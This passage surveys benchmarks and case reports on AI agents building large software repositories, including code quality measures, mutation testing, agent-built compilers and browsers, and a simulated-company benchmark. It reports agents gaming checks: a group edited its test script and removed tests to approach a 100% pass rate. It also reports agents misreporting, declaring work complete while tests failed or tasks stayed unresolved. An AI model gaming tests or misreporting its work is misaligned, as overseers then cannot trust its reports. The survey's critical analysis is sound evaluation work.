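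Training with about 11,000 attempts brought a 35-billion-parameter model within 2.5 points of the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. According to DeepSeek's model card, the changes in V4.1-Flash's later training came from large-scale automated production of agent tasks and environments. A model's NL2Repo-Bench score may therefore depend heavily on how much it was trained on this kind of task, and a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models on the benchmark does not necessarily mean an equally smaller gap in other software work.

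## Maintainability, other qualities and self-testing of generated repositories

Most of the results so far, including the training gains on NL2Repo-Bench, are test scores. But a repository can pass its tests and still be insecure, slow or hard to extend. An agent that can't see the graders' tests also needs to be able to test software to find its own mistakes. RAL-Bench, SlopCodeBench and TestSuiteBench, all from 2026, measure some of what test scores leave out.

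### Scoring five qualities besides correctness

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, built RAL-Bench from 38 Python projects on GitHub, such as the web library requests. They wrote a short requirements document for each project from its README, public functions, usage examples and source code, and removed details that would give away the implementation. The model receives this document and the names of the modules and packages that the tests use. On one library, which hides messages in other data, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the tests without these names and 67% with them.

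The tests treat the application as a black box, and Pan and colleagues kept only those that the original project passes. Each project has between 10 and 19 functional tests, which is very few for a project like pygments, which has 109,500 lines. To check the tests, the researchers planted two faults in every project. The tests caught all 76 but may still miss subtler faults.

A separate quality score combines five measures, most of them relative to the original project:

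| Quality | Weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 36% | r / (1 + r), where r is the generated code's Maintainability Index divided by the original's |
| Security | 24% | (b + 1) / (g + 1), capped at 1, where g and b are the high-risk issues an automatic scan finds in the generated code and the original |
| Robustness | 16% | Share of tests passed that use invalid, extreme or unexpected input |
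| Efficiency | 12% | Original's running time divided by the generated program's, capped at 1 |
| Resource use | 12% | The same comparison for memory and processor use, averaged |

The Maintainability Index is a standard measure that is generally higher for simpler code. The weights follow an earlier survey in which experts ranked maintainability and security highest. Weighting all five qualities equally barely changes the models' ranking.

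The maintainability formula makes the total score misleadingly low. If the generated code has the same index as the original, r is 1 and the maintainability score is only 0.5, so a program that matched the original in every respect would get only 82% overall.

### What the models scored on RAL-Bench

The 16 models date from 2025 or earlier. Each wrote the whole repository in one output and could not run it.

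| Model | Functional tests | Quality score | Maintainability | Security | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.9% | 50.6% | 31.5% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | 43.4% | 56.1% | 34.8% | 89.5% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 57.1% | 33.9% | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.3% | 49.6% | 30.2% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 57.5% | 33.8% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
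| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.4% | 58.1% | 34.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7% | 56.4% | 34.5% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| o1 | 33.9% | 55.4% | 37.4% | 92.1% | 74.1% |
| o3 | 30.3% | 55.4% | 35.0% | 96.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.9% | 51.3% | 36.1% | 89.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 55.1% | 36.9% | 97.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 35.2% | 26.3% | 54.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 57.6% | 37.5% | 96.1% | 84.1% |
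| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 27.3% | 52.9% | 37.3% | 92.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.4% | 46.3% | 32.3% | 81.6% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.2% | 28.0% | 12.4% | 56.8% | 38.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model tested, has a higher quality score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though it passed fewer functional tests. One likely reason is that a program that does less has simpler code and fewer places for a security scan to find problems. The security and maintainability scores are therefore hard to interpret for programs that fail most of their functional tests. The efficiency and resource use scores, in contrast, partly measure correctness again, because a program gets zero if it fails the tests used to measure them.

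Pan and colleagues stress that no model passed more than 45% of the functional tests, but GPT-5.2 rose from 41.8% to 49.7% when they clarified the requirements. That gain is larger than the gap between first and sixth place in the table, though they describe the effect of prompt wording as small.

*Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) uses RAL-Bench to compare one-shot generation with agents and with methods that improve a repository over several attempts.

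### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), published in March and expanded in May, agents develop 36 programs feature by feature. Each program has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. SlopCodeBench measures correctness and code quality at every checkpoint, whereas ViBench 2.0, which also uses successive requests, grades only the final product.

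One task is to build a tool for searching source code. The first version searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code, the fourth can also correct what it finds, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second. The agent keeps its code between versions but not its conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design by reading the code.

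The requirements describe only what a user or another program can observe, and the agent chooses the internal design. The tests are hidden. A checkpoint counts as fully solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. A more lenient score counts only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements state or show directly. These are some of the results for the 15 models:

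| Model | Fully solved | Core tests solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

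No agent fully solved every checkpoint of any program.

### How to calculate erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop typically adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass:

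mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a to-do program has a `main` function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16, and four other functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 3 each. The mass of `main` is 16 × √100 = 160, and the mass of each other function is 3 × √16 = 12. Erosion is 160/208, or 0.77. If the programmer split `main` into two functions with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would fall to zero.

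Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines flagged by a rule or duplicated elsewhere) / (all lines)

The measure uses 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. The researchers based the rules partly on verbose code they had seen agents write, so the measure may be better at detecting wasteful patterns in agents' code than in people's.

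Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the `main` function of the program forge instead of creating new functions. Over eight checkpoints, `main` grew from 38 to 240 lines and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

Training may encourage models to write long code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites evidence that training on human ratings rewards longer answers and that a common form of reinforcement learning can also lengthen outputs. These studies did not examine code quality, so this is only a possible explanation.

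### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 versions of each. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human repositories, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Popular projects scored about the same as hobby projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, but more slowly. The typical increase from one sampled version to the next was 0.005, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for agents.

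The rates of increase are hard to compare because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the amount of work between two sampled versions of a human repository varies. People and agents also wrote different programs. A high score isn't always a sign of carelessness. The widely used transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

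The instructions also matter. The standard prompt told agents that all they needed to do was satisfy the specification completely. A second prompt, "anti-slop", asked for clean code without very large functions, needless checks or heavy nesting.

| Model | Erosion, standard | Erosion, anti-slop | Verbosity, standard | Verbosity, anti-slop | Fully solved, standard | Fully solved, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
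| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository. A third prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, had a smaller effect. The two quality prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. Even with them, quality tended to decline as the programs grew, except with GPT-5.4 under the anti-slop prompt. GPT-5.5's fully solved rate fell by more than five points, but one early mistake can spoil every later checkpoint, so a few mistakes could account for much of the drop.

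### Newer models and live complexity reports

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench programs. Whenever an agent changed code, it received general advice on writing maintainable code. Some agents also received a report listing every function with a complexity above 6 that they had just changed.

With the advice alone, final erosion was 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding the reports removed nearly all of this erosion for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 had little left to remove because the advice had already lowered its erosion by 0.38.

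Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged eligible single-use helper functions back into the code that called them and recalculated erosion, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for the three models other than Claude Haiku 5.5. Splitting can still make code easier to read, and in 17 of the 20 largest reductions they reviewed by hand, the agent had divided the code into meaningful, testable parts. The total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% for these three models.

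The researchers describe test pass rates on SlopCodeBench as close to saturation, which doesn't mean that newer models fully solve most checkpoints.

### Do the measures predict failure?

Erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

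The live reports are a stronger test, because they changed erosion directly. If erosion caused failures in programs of this size, removing nearly all of it should have raised the test scores. Adding reports on both complexity and missing tests changed the four models' scores by between −5.8 and 0.0 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. However, one combined analysis found slightly lower odds of passing a test. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, but they haven't tested this.

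In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured maintainability by having agents build on existing code. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of some functions in each repository, and had an agent write them again. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human-written ones. Both starting versions passed the same tests.

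In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM-4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Part of the gap could be because the human code is public and the models may have seen it in training.

Changes to input checks and error handling helped explain which tasks failed, while the complexity and verbosity of the starting code did not. For example, the agent's version might return nothing where the human function raised an error for a missing value. Among tasks where only one version led to success, such changes raised the odds that it was the human version by a factor of 1.83. Even so, Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures on agent-written code to these changes.

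Agent-written code seems somewhat harder for agents to build on, but erosion and verbosity don't explain why. On current evidence, they mostly measure how the code differs from typical human code. People may still find agent-written code harder to read and review, but these experiments did not test that.

### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. Researchers make many copies of a working program, change one behaviour in each, and run the tests on these altered copies, called mutants. The suite catches a mutant if a test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

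Suppose the command `delete 3 5` in a to-do program should delete tasks 3 and 5. A mutant might ignore every number after the first. A test that deletes only task 3 would miss this fault because both the original and the mutant would pass. A test that deletes both tasks and checks that they are gone would catch it.

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used this method in *TestSuiteBench* on 165 of the command-line programs in ProgramBench, with an average of 74 mutants each. A coding agent wrote a detailed requirements document for each program from its tests, and other agents tried to use it. The team corrected the document until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures in the agents' tests. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one of the original tests.

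The agents had to write a complete test suite from the document alone. In a separate task, they had to write the program from the same document. The last row is the average of the six models.

| Model | Faults caught | Tests that pass on the original | Original tests passed by the agent's program | Cost of test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
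| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |
| Average | 38.2% | 87.5% | 81.6% | $2.57 |

### Why the agents' tests miss faults

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. However, the 82% of tests passed and the 38% of faults caught measure different things. A program with one of these faults would usually still pass more than 99% of the original tests, so the faults are hard for a test suite to catch. The agents' programs were also far from finished. A program that passes 92.7% of the median 679 tests still fails about 50.

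Most of the agents' tests were correct but checked too little. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the original suites, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer and caught more faults. For example, according to the document for the code-search program ast-grep, the `run` command accepts several files. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and caught a mutant that ignored the second, which GPT-5.6 Sol missed because it tested with only one.

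A test can also use the right input but check the result too loosely. One ast-grep mutant produced a script for a different shell when asked for one for the command-line shell Elvish. Claude Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the mutant passed.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol could run the original program while writing its tests. The share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The main difficulty seems to be choosing what to test, which may also help explain the low scores on ProgramBench.

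### Deciding when the work is finished

An agent building something new usually has only its own tests to check whether the program works. If the program had ten faults like the TestSuiteBench mutants and the agent fixed every fault its tests detected, four or five would remain on average at Claude Opus 5's detection rate, and about eight at GPT-5.6 Luna's. All of the agent's tests would still pass. Persistence would help the agents on NL2Repo-Bench that stopped too early, but an agent that works until its own tests pass would still leave these faults in place.

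The real number could be higher or lower, because the mutants may not resemble the mistakes agents make. An agent that misreads a requirement may write the same mistake into both the program and its test, which would hide the fault. The high share of correct tests suggests that this is uncommon when the requirements are very detailed. With ordinary developer documentation for 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught only 4.0% of the faults, compared with 25.5% using the detailed documents.

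Simple ways of adding self-testing have had disappointing results. On RAL-Bench, GPT-5.2's functional score fell from 41.8% to 37.7% when it wrote its own tests and made one round of repairs based on them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the generated tests gave the model an incomplete or biased target. A test can also run a line without checking its result, and Chapados and colleagues found no detectable improvement in correctness when they told agents which of their new lines no test had run.

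More reasoning effort helps with writing tests. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the TestSuiteBench faults at its low reasoning setting and 46.5% at "xhigh", for about five times the cost. Combining test suites from different models helped less. The combined suites from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 59% of all mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone.

An agent could also use mutation testing on its own program by creating mutants, which are copies with planted faults, and adding tests until the tests catch the faults. Claude Opus 5 appears to have tried creating mutants for 33 of the 165 programs without being told to. Egashira and colleagues see potential in this approach but did not test whether it improves the results.

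## Case reports of very large programs built by agents

Agents miss many faults when they have to write their own tests. For most of the largest programs they have built, they also had tests that people had developed over years, or an existing program that produced the right answers. The evidence about these projects comes from case reports, in which a team describes a single build, usually its own.

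A successful case shows that such a build is possible with a given model and setup, but it is weak evidence of how often the same setup would succeed. If a team makes one attempt and succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. This interval also assumes that the team would have published a failure. If ten companies try and only the successful one writes about it, the published success rate is 100%, while the actual rate is 10%.

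### Claude's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and cost just under $20,000 in model charges.

The project had no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own container on a copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes and deleted the text file. A script then started a new session with an empty context, and the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes left in earlier sessions.

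This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to divide among the agents. It stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection. Suppose one of 64 selected files causes the failure. Compiling half of them with GCC and testing again shows which half contains the problem, so six rounds are enough to find the file. Each agent could search a different selection and fix a different bug.

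Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention". This is more accurate for the individual sessions than for the whole project, because Carlini chose part of the internal design, found test suites and spent most of the effort on the tests and environment. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini also lists several faults:

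- On x86 processors, it needs GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux, because its own version takes up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, have bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations turned off.
- It can't build every project, so it isn't yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.

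Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with only partial success.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Lattner compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. However, the term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code, and Claude's training data very likely included open-source compilers.

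This case is more informative than a single success because Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini doesn't report how many attempts each model made.

### A larger compiler for $44

In August 2026, the EvoX Genesis system built another C compiler in Rust, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* that the build took 123.4 hours and cost $44.38 in model charges. Counting comments and blank lines, the repository has 248,989 lines, of which 219,676 are Rust.

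The project went through 1,019 recorded agent sessions. Genesis discards an agent's conversation at the end of each session, so everything that later agents need has to be in the repository:

1. **Starting point.** An agent receives the latest accepted version of the project and responsibility for one folder. It can read the whole repository but change only its own part.
2. **Context.** Each folder can have a file called CONTEXT.md, which describes the folder's interfaces and constraints. Genesis builds the agent's prompt from these files, from the top of the repository down to the agent's folder.
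3. **Delegation.** A manager agent divides its job and starts other agents in subfolders. They can delegate further, and the agents at the lowest level write and test the code.
4. **Review.** The manager checks the returned code and its test results, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Only accepted code becomes part of the version that later agents receive.

In one case, an agent accidentally added a 74,107-line file that the compiler had generated, and its manager removed the file three seconds later.

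People wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites, set the limits and started each of the two main phases. The compiler passed all 220 tests in c-testsuite and 32 of 36 LLVM tests. The team also used Csmith to generate 100 random C programs and compared their results under the new compiler with those under Clang, an established compiler. At first, 61 programs matched. After repairs, 93 did, and the other seven ran out of time under both compilers. All 93 still passed in a later version.

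These tests are less demanding than Carlini's. Their largest program is SQLite, while Claude's compiler built the Linux kernel. The results therefore don't show that Genesis did the same job for less than 1% of the price.

Genesis cost less mainly because its price per token was lower. It used more tokens, about 4.2 billion compared with 2.1 billion for Carlini's agents, if both teams counted them in the same way. Building a separate compiler with GLM 5.2 took Genesis 2.3 billion tokens and cost $763. None of these figures includes the researchers' time.

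### Agents that can change their own tests

Huang and colleagues used the GLM 5.2 compiler to test whether new agents could continue an existing project. One group of agents ran GLM 5.2 and the other ran DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both groups received the same repository and an instruction to finish the remaining work and reach a 100% pass rate.

The DeepSeek group passed 1,558 of 1,870 LLVM tests at first and all 1,820 remaining tests at the end, but much of the apparent improvement came from changes to the testing. An audit found that the test script had wrongly failed 190 correct programs. The group also removed 50 tests for documented reasons, such as unsupported features. At least 72 other tests went from failing to passing because of compiler repairs or further changes to the script. The GLM group ended with a shorter list of tests and passed 1,445 of 1,448.

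New agents could clearly take over the project, even when they used a different model. But the final percentages can't be used to rank the two models, because each group took a different test. A fixed list that the agents couldn't edit would have avoided this problem.

Huang and colleagues ran each project once and did not compare Genesis with a simpler arrangement. Its folder notes and reviews may have helped, but no one has measured how much. In the controlled tests of agent teams, extra organisation brought only modest gains over a single agent with a similar budget.

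### Rewriting part of MESA

Genesis also rewrote part of MESA, a program that astronomers use to simulate how stars change over time. It turned 13 modules with 139,414 lines of Fortran into 89,946 lines of Rust in 33.2 hours for $10.64. On six test calculations, the outputs differed from the original's by at most about three parts in a billion. The Rust versions ran 1.55 to 6.87 times as fast as the Fortran ones, although the two were built with different compilers.

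The Rust library leaves out MESA's main engine for simulating stars and covers only selected functions in two of the 13 modules. Those two modules have 45,894 lines in Fortran but only 3,005 in Rust, not counting tests.

Another Genesis project, a program for drawing 3D graphics in a browser, passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages in a conformance suite, which tests whether software follows a standard. But only 16 of 38 selected pages made with the graphics library three.js looked close enough to the correct image.

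### Cursor's web browser

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes a web browser built by hundreds of agents at the company behind Cursor. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

The first attempts at coordination failed. Agents had equal roles and claimed tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's agents used locks too, but with a separate file for each task, which may be why they didn't have the same trouble with locking.

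Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design that replaced this one. A main planner divides the project and can hand whole areas to other planners. Workers complete individual tasks on their own copies of the code and send back a report that includes any concerns. Nobody steered the agents during a run, but Lin's team changed the instructions between runs.

Cursor's system has a similar structure to Genesis, but it accepted changes that didn't compile. When Lin required every change to be correct, one small error could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it. Lin therefore allowed a low, steady rate of errors and suggests a separate clean-up before any release.

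### Did the browser work, and who wrote it?

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The blogger also went back through 100 versions and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*).

Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the system sometimes leaves the code incomplete, and added a newer version that fixed the build. It is unclear whether agents made the repairs without help. Willison (2026) then built the browser and opened two websites, and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the pages were readable and mostly correct, with obvious display faults.

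Critics also disputed the claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. Another Hacker News user, nindalf, pointed out that it depended on existing packages for reading HTML and CSS and for running JavaScript. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of these parts, and began removing them. But Lin also said the agents were developing much of the engine themselves, including most of the page layout and drawing. JavaScript still didn't work in late January, because an agent had switched it off while others were building its engine.

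R&D World quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, as calling the agent-built browser's code "a tangle of spaghetti". In July, Lin (2026) wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

The repository's size is poor evidence of what the agents achieved, because the count of 3.16 million lines of Rust includes borrowed code, test data and the agents' working files. After criticising the project, embedding-shapes built a simpler browser with a single agent in three days. That browser has 20,000 lines and uses no outside Rust packages, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*).

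### The cases side by side

| | Claude's C compiler | Genesis C compiler | Genesis MESA rewrite | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100,000 | 248,989 | 89,946 | Over 1 million |
| Time | 2 weeks | 123.4 hours | 33.2 hours | About a week for the main run |
| Model charges | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 | $10.64 | No price published |
| Source of correct answers | Test suites, GCC | Test suites, Clang | The Fortran original | Web standards, reference images |
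| Human steering | Wrote tests and changed them during the project | Wrote the specification and started two phases | Set the scope and chose the test calculations | Changed instructions between runs |
| Known defects | Inefficient output, needs GCC for part of Linux | Four LLVM tests not passed | Main engine and some functions missing | Build errors, display faults, JavaScript off |

The compilers and the MESA rewrite had an existing program to check against, as in MirrorCode's gotree run. The browser agents had detailed standards and could compare screenshots with reference images, but they had less exact feedback on whether each part worked. Their result was also the most disputed. The weaker feedback may be only part of the reason, because the browser was also a larger project and its agent system tolerated errors.

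Teams also choose projects such as compilers and databases partly because ready-made tests exist for them. Willison called conformance suites the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. These teams' successes may therefore not carry over to software without such tests.

Cursor's next project had clearer grading. Lin's team had agents rebuild SQLite in Rust from its documentation, then ran hidden SQL tests on the result. With Grok 4.5, a redesigned system passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Lin's team paused the old system before its second hour because it had got out of control. The new system also did better with every other combination of models tested. Both systems had the same models and time limit, so this comparison is better evidence for the new design than the browser project was, although Cursor ran it itself.

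### Newer projects in late 2026

In October, the developer Senko Rašić had Claude start building another browser to see how a fully autonomous system would handle a large project over time. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) shows the browser displaying a post on X after seven weeks. This looks like progress, because X's website depends on JavaScript, which didn't work in Cursor's browser in January, but one page is little evidence of how the browser handles the rest of the web.

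According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang said that Codex agents built the advertising product for ChatGPT without any human-written code. No earlier program could supply the right answers for testing this product. InfoQ's headline describes a $100M product built in six weeks. The team used several layers of testing, and people reviewed the agents' changes in batches. Yang also named poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents as problems, and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the story because it sells Codex, but the case suggests that agents can write all the code for a real product when people keep checking the work.

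## From repository scores to software engineering work

OpenAI's agents wrote all the code for ChatGPT's advertising product, but people still reviewed their changes. Most repository benchmarks leave out review and other parts of an engineer's job.

Suppose a company asks an engineer to add reminders to its to-do app. The engineer first has to find out what people want. The sales team may want an email for every task, while the support team already gets complaints about too many emails, and someone has to settle the conflict. The company may also have a messaging service that the reminders should use. After the engineer writes the code, a colleague reviews it. The engineer then releases it without losing anyone's tasks, and fixes it a year later when the email provider changes its rules.

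In NL2Repo-Bench, the same request would arrive as a long document specifying the name, inputs and behaviour of every function. Nobody would disagree about the requirements, the workspace would start empty, and the job would end with the tests. Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 include some of the work that NL2Repo-Bench leaves out, but none covers a program over years of use.

### Assignments in a simulated company

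*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan et al., 2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments in a simulated software company, each based on a different open-source project. The agent starts with a handoff note of just over 200 words, the project's code, a project board, documents, chat logs and earlier code changes. It can also message 26 colleagues, all played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that, on average, six of those colleagues hold requirements the agent needs. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, write and test the code, and hand it over with a report. The reference solution to an assignment adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average.

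The agent also has to work with outdated and incomplete information. Some documents describe plans the company has since rejected, as Antipov (2026) explains in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*. Colleagues may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to someone else or delay replying.

Hidden tests are used to score each assignment. One score is the share of new-feature tests that pass. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes and the agent has broken nothing that worked before, so one missed requirement can make the whole assignment incomplete.

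| Model | New-feature tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. With 101 assignments, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's completion rate is about 3% to 15%, so its one-assignment lead over the second-place model could easily be due to chance.

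Lei et al. found that Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it often did not ask again. Cornelißen counts 153 such cases out of 450, and Antipov adds that hours of working time remained. The agent also failed tests involving requirements it already had, which made up 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

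The agent's final reports were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements they listed as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests. In one project, the agent declared the work complete while its notes still listed eight unresolved tasks.

To measure the effect of the missing information, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start. Both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the new-feature tests, bringing GPT-6 Astra's pass rate to nearly 79%, but neither completed more assignments. This is surprising because, if each assignment had five or six independent parts, raising the chance of getting each part right from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from roughly 8% to roughly 27%.

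Most of the extra passes must have been in assignments that still failed other tests. Perhaps nearly every assignment has one part that is too hard for these models. The tests might also check details that even the full requirements leave out, as Ding and colleagues suspect of NL2Repo-Bench.

### Is the simulated company harder than a real one?

Repository benchmarks are probably harsher than ordinary software work in some ways. The agent is new to the project, and few teams would ask a newcomer to finish 3,000 lines across 60 files in a day. The agent also gets only one attempt, whereas in most teams a reviewer who noticed a missing requirement would send the code back, and the author would fix it the same afternoon.

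The colleagues' unhelpfulness is also a design choice. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with simulated colleagues, makes them difficult by instructing them to keep replies short, answer only one of several questions in a message, and never hint at what they are holding back. A real colleague who wanted the feature to work might volunteer more. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instead builds its simulated users from recorded sessions between people and coding agents, but only those in which the user objected to something the agent did.

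In other ways the simulated company is easier than a real one. The tests exist before the agent starts, so every requirement has a fixed right answer, while real customers often don't know what they want until they see a first version. Cornelißen points out that the paper doesn't examine whether real colleagues would respond differently. Only a score from human engineers given the same note, colleagues and time limit could show how hard the assignments are.

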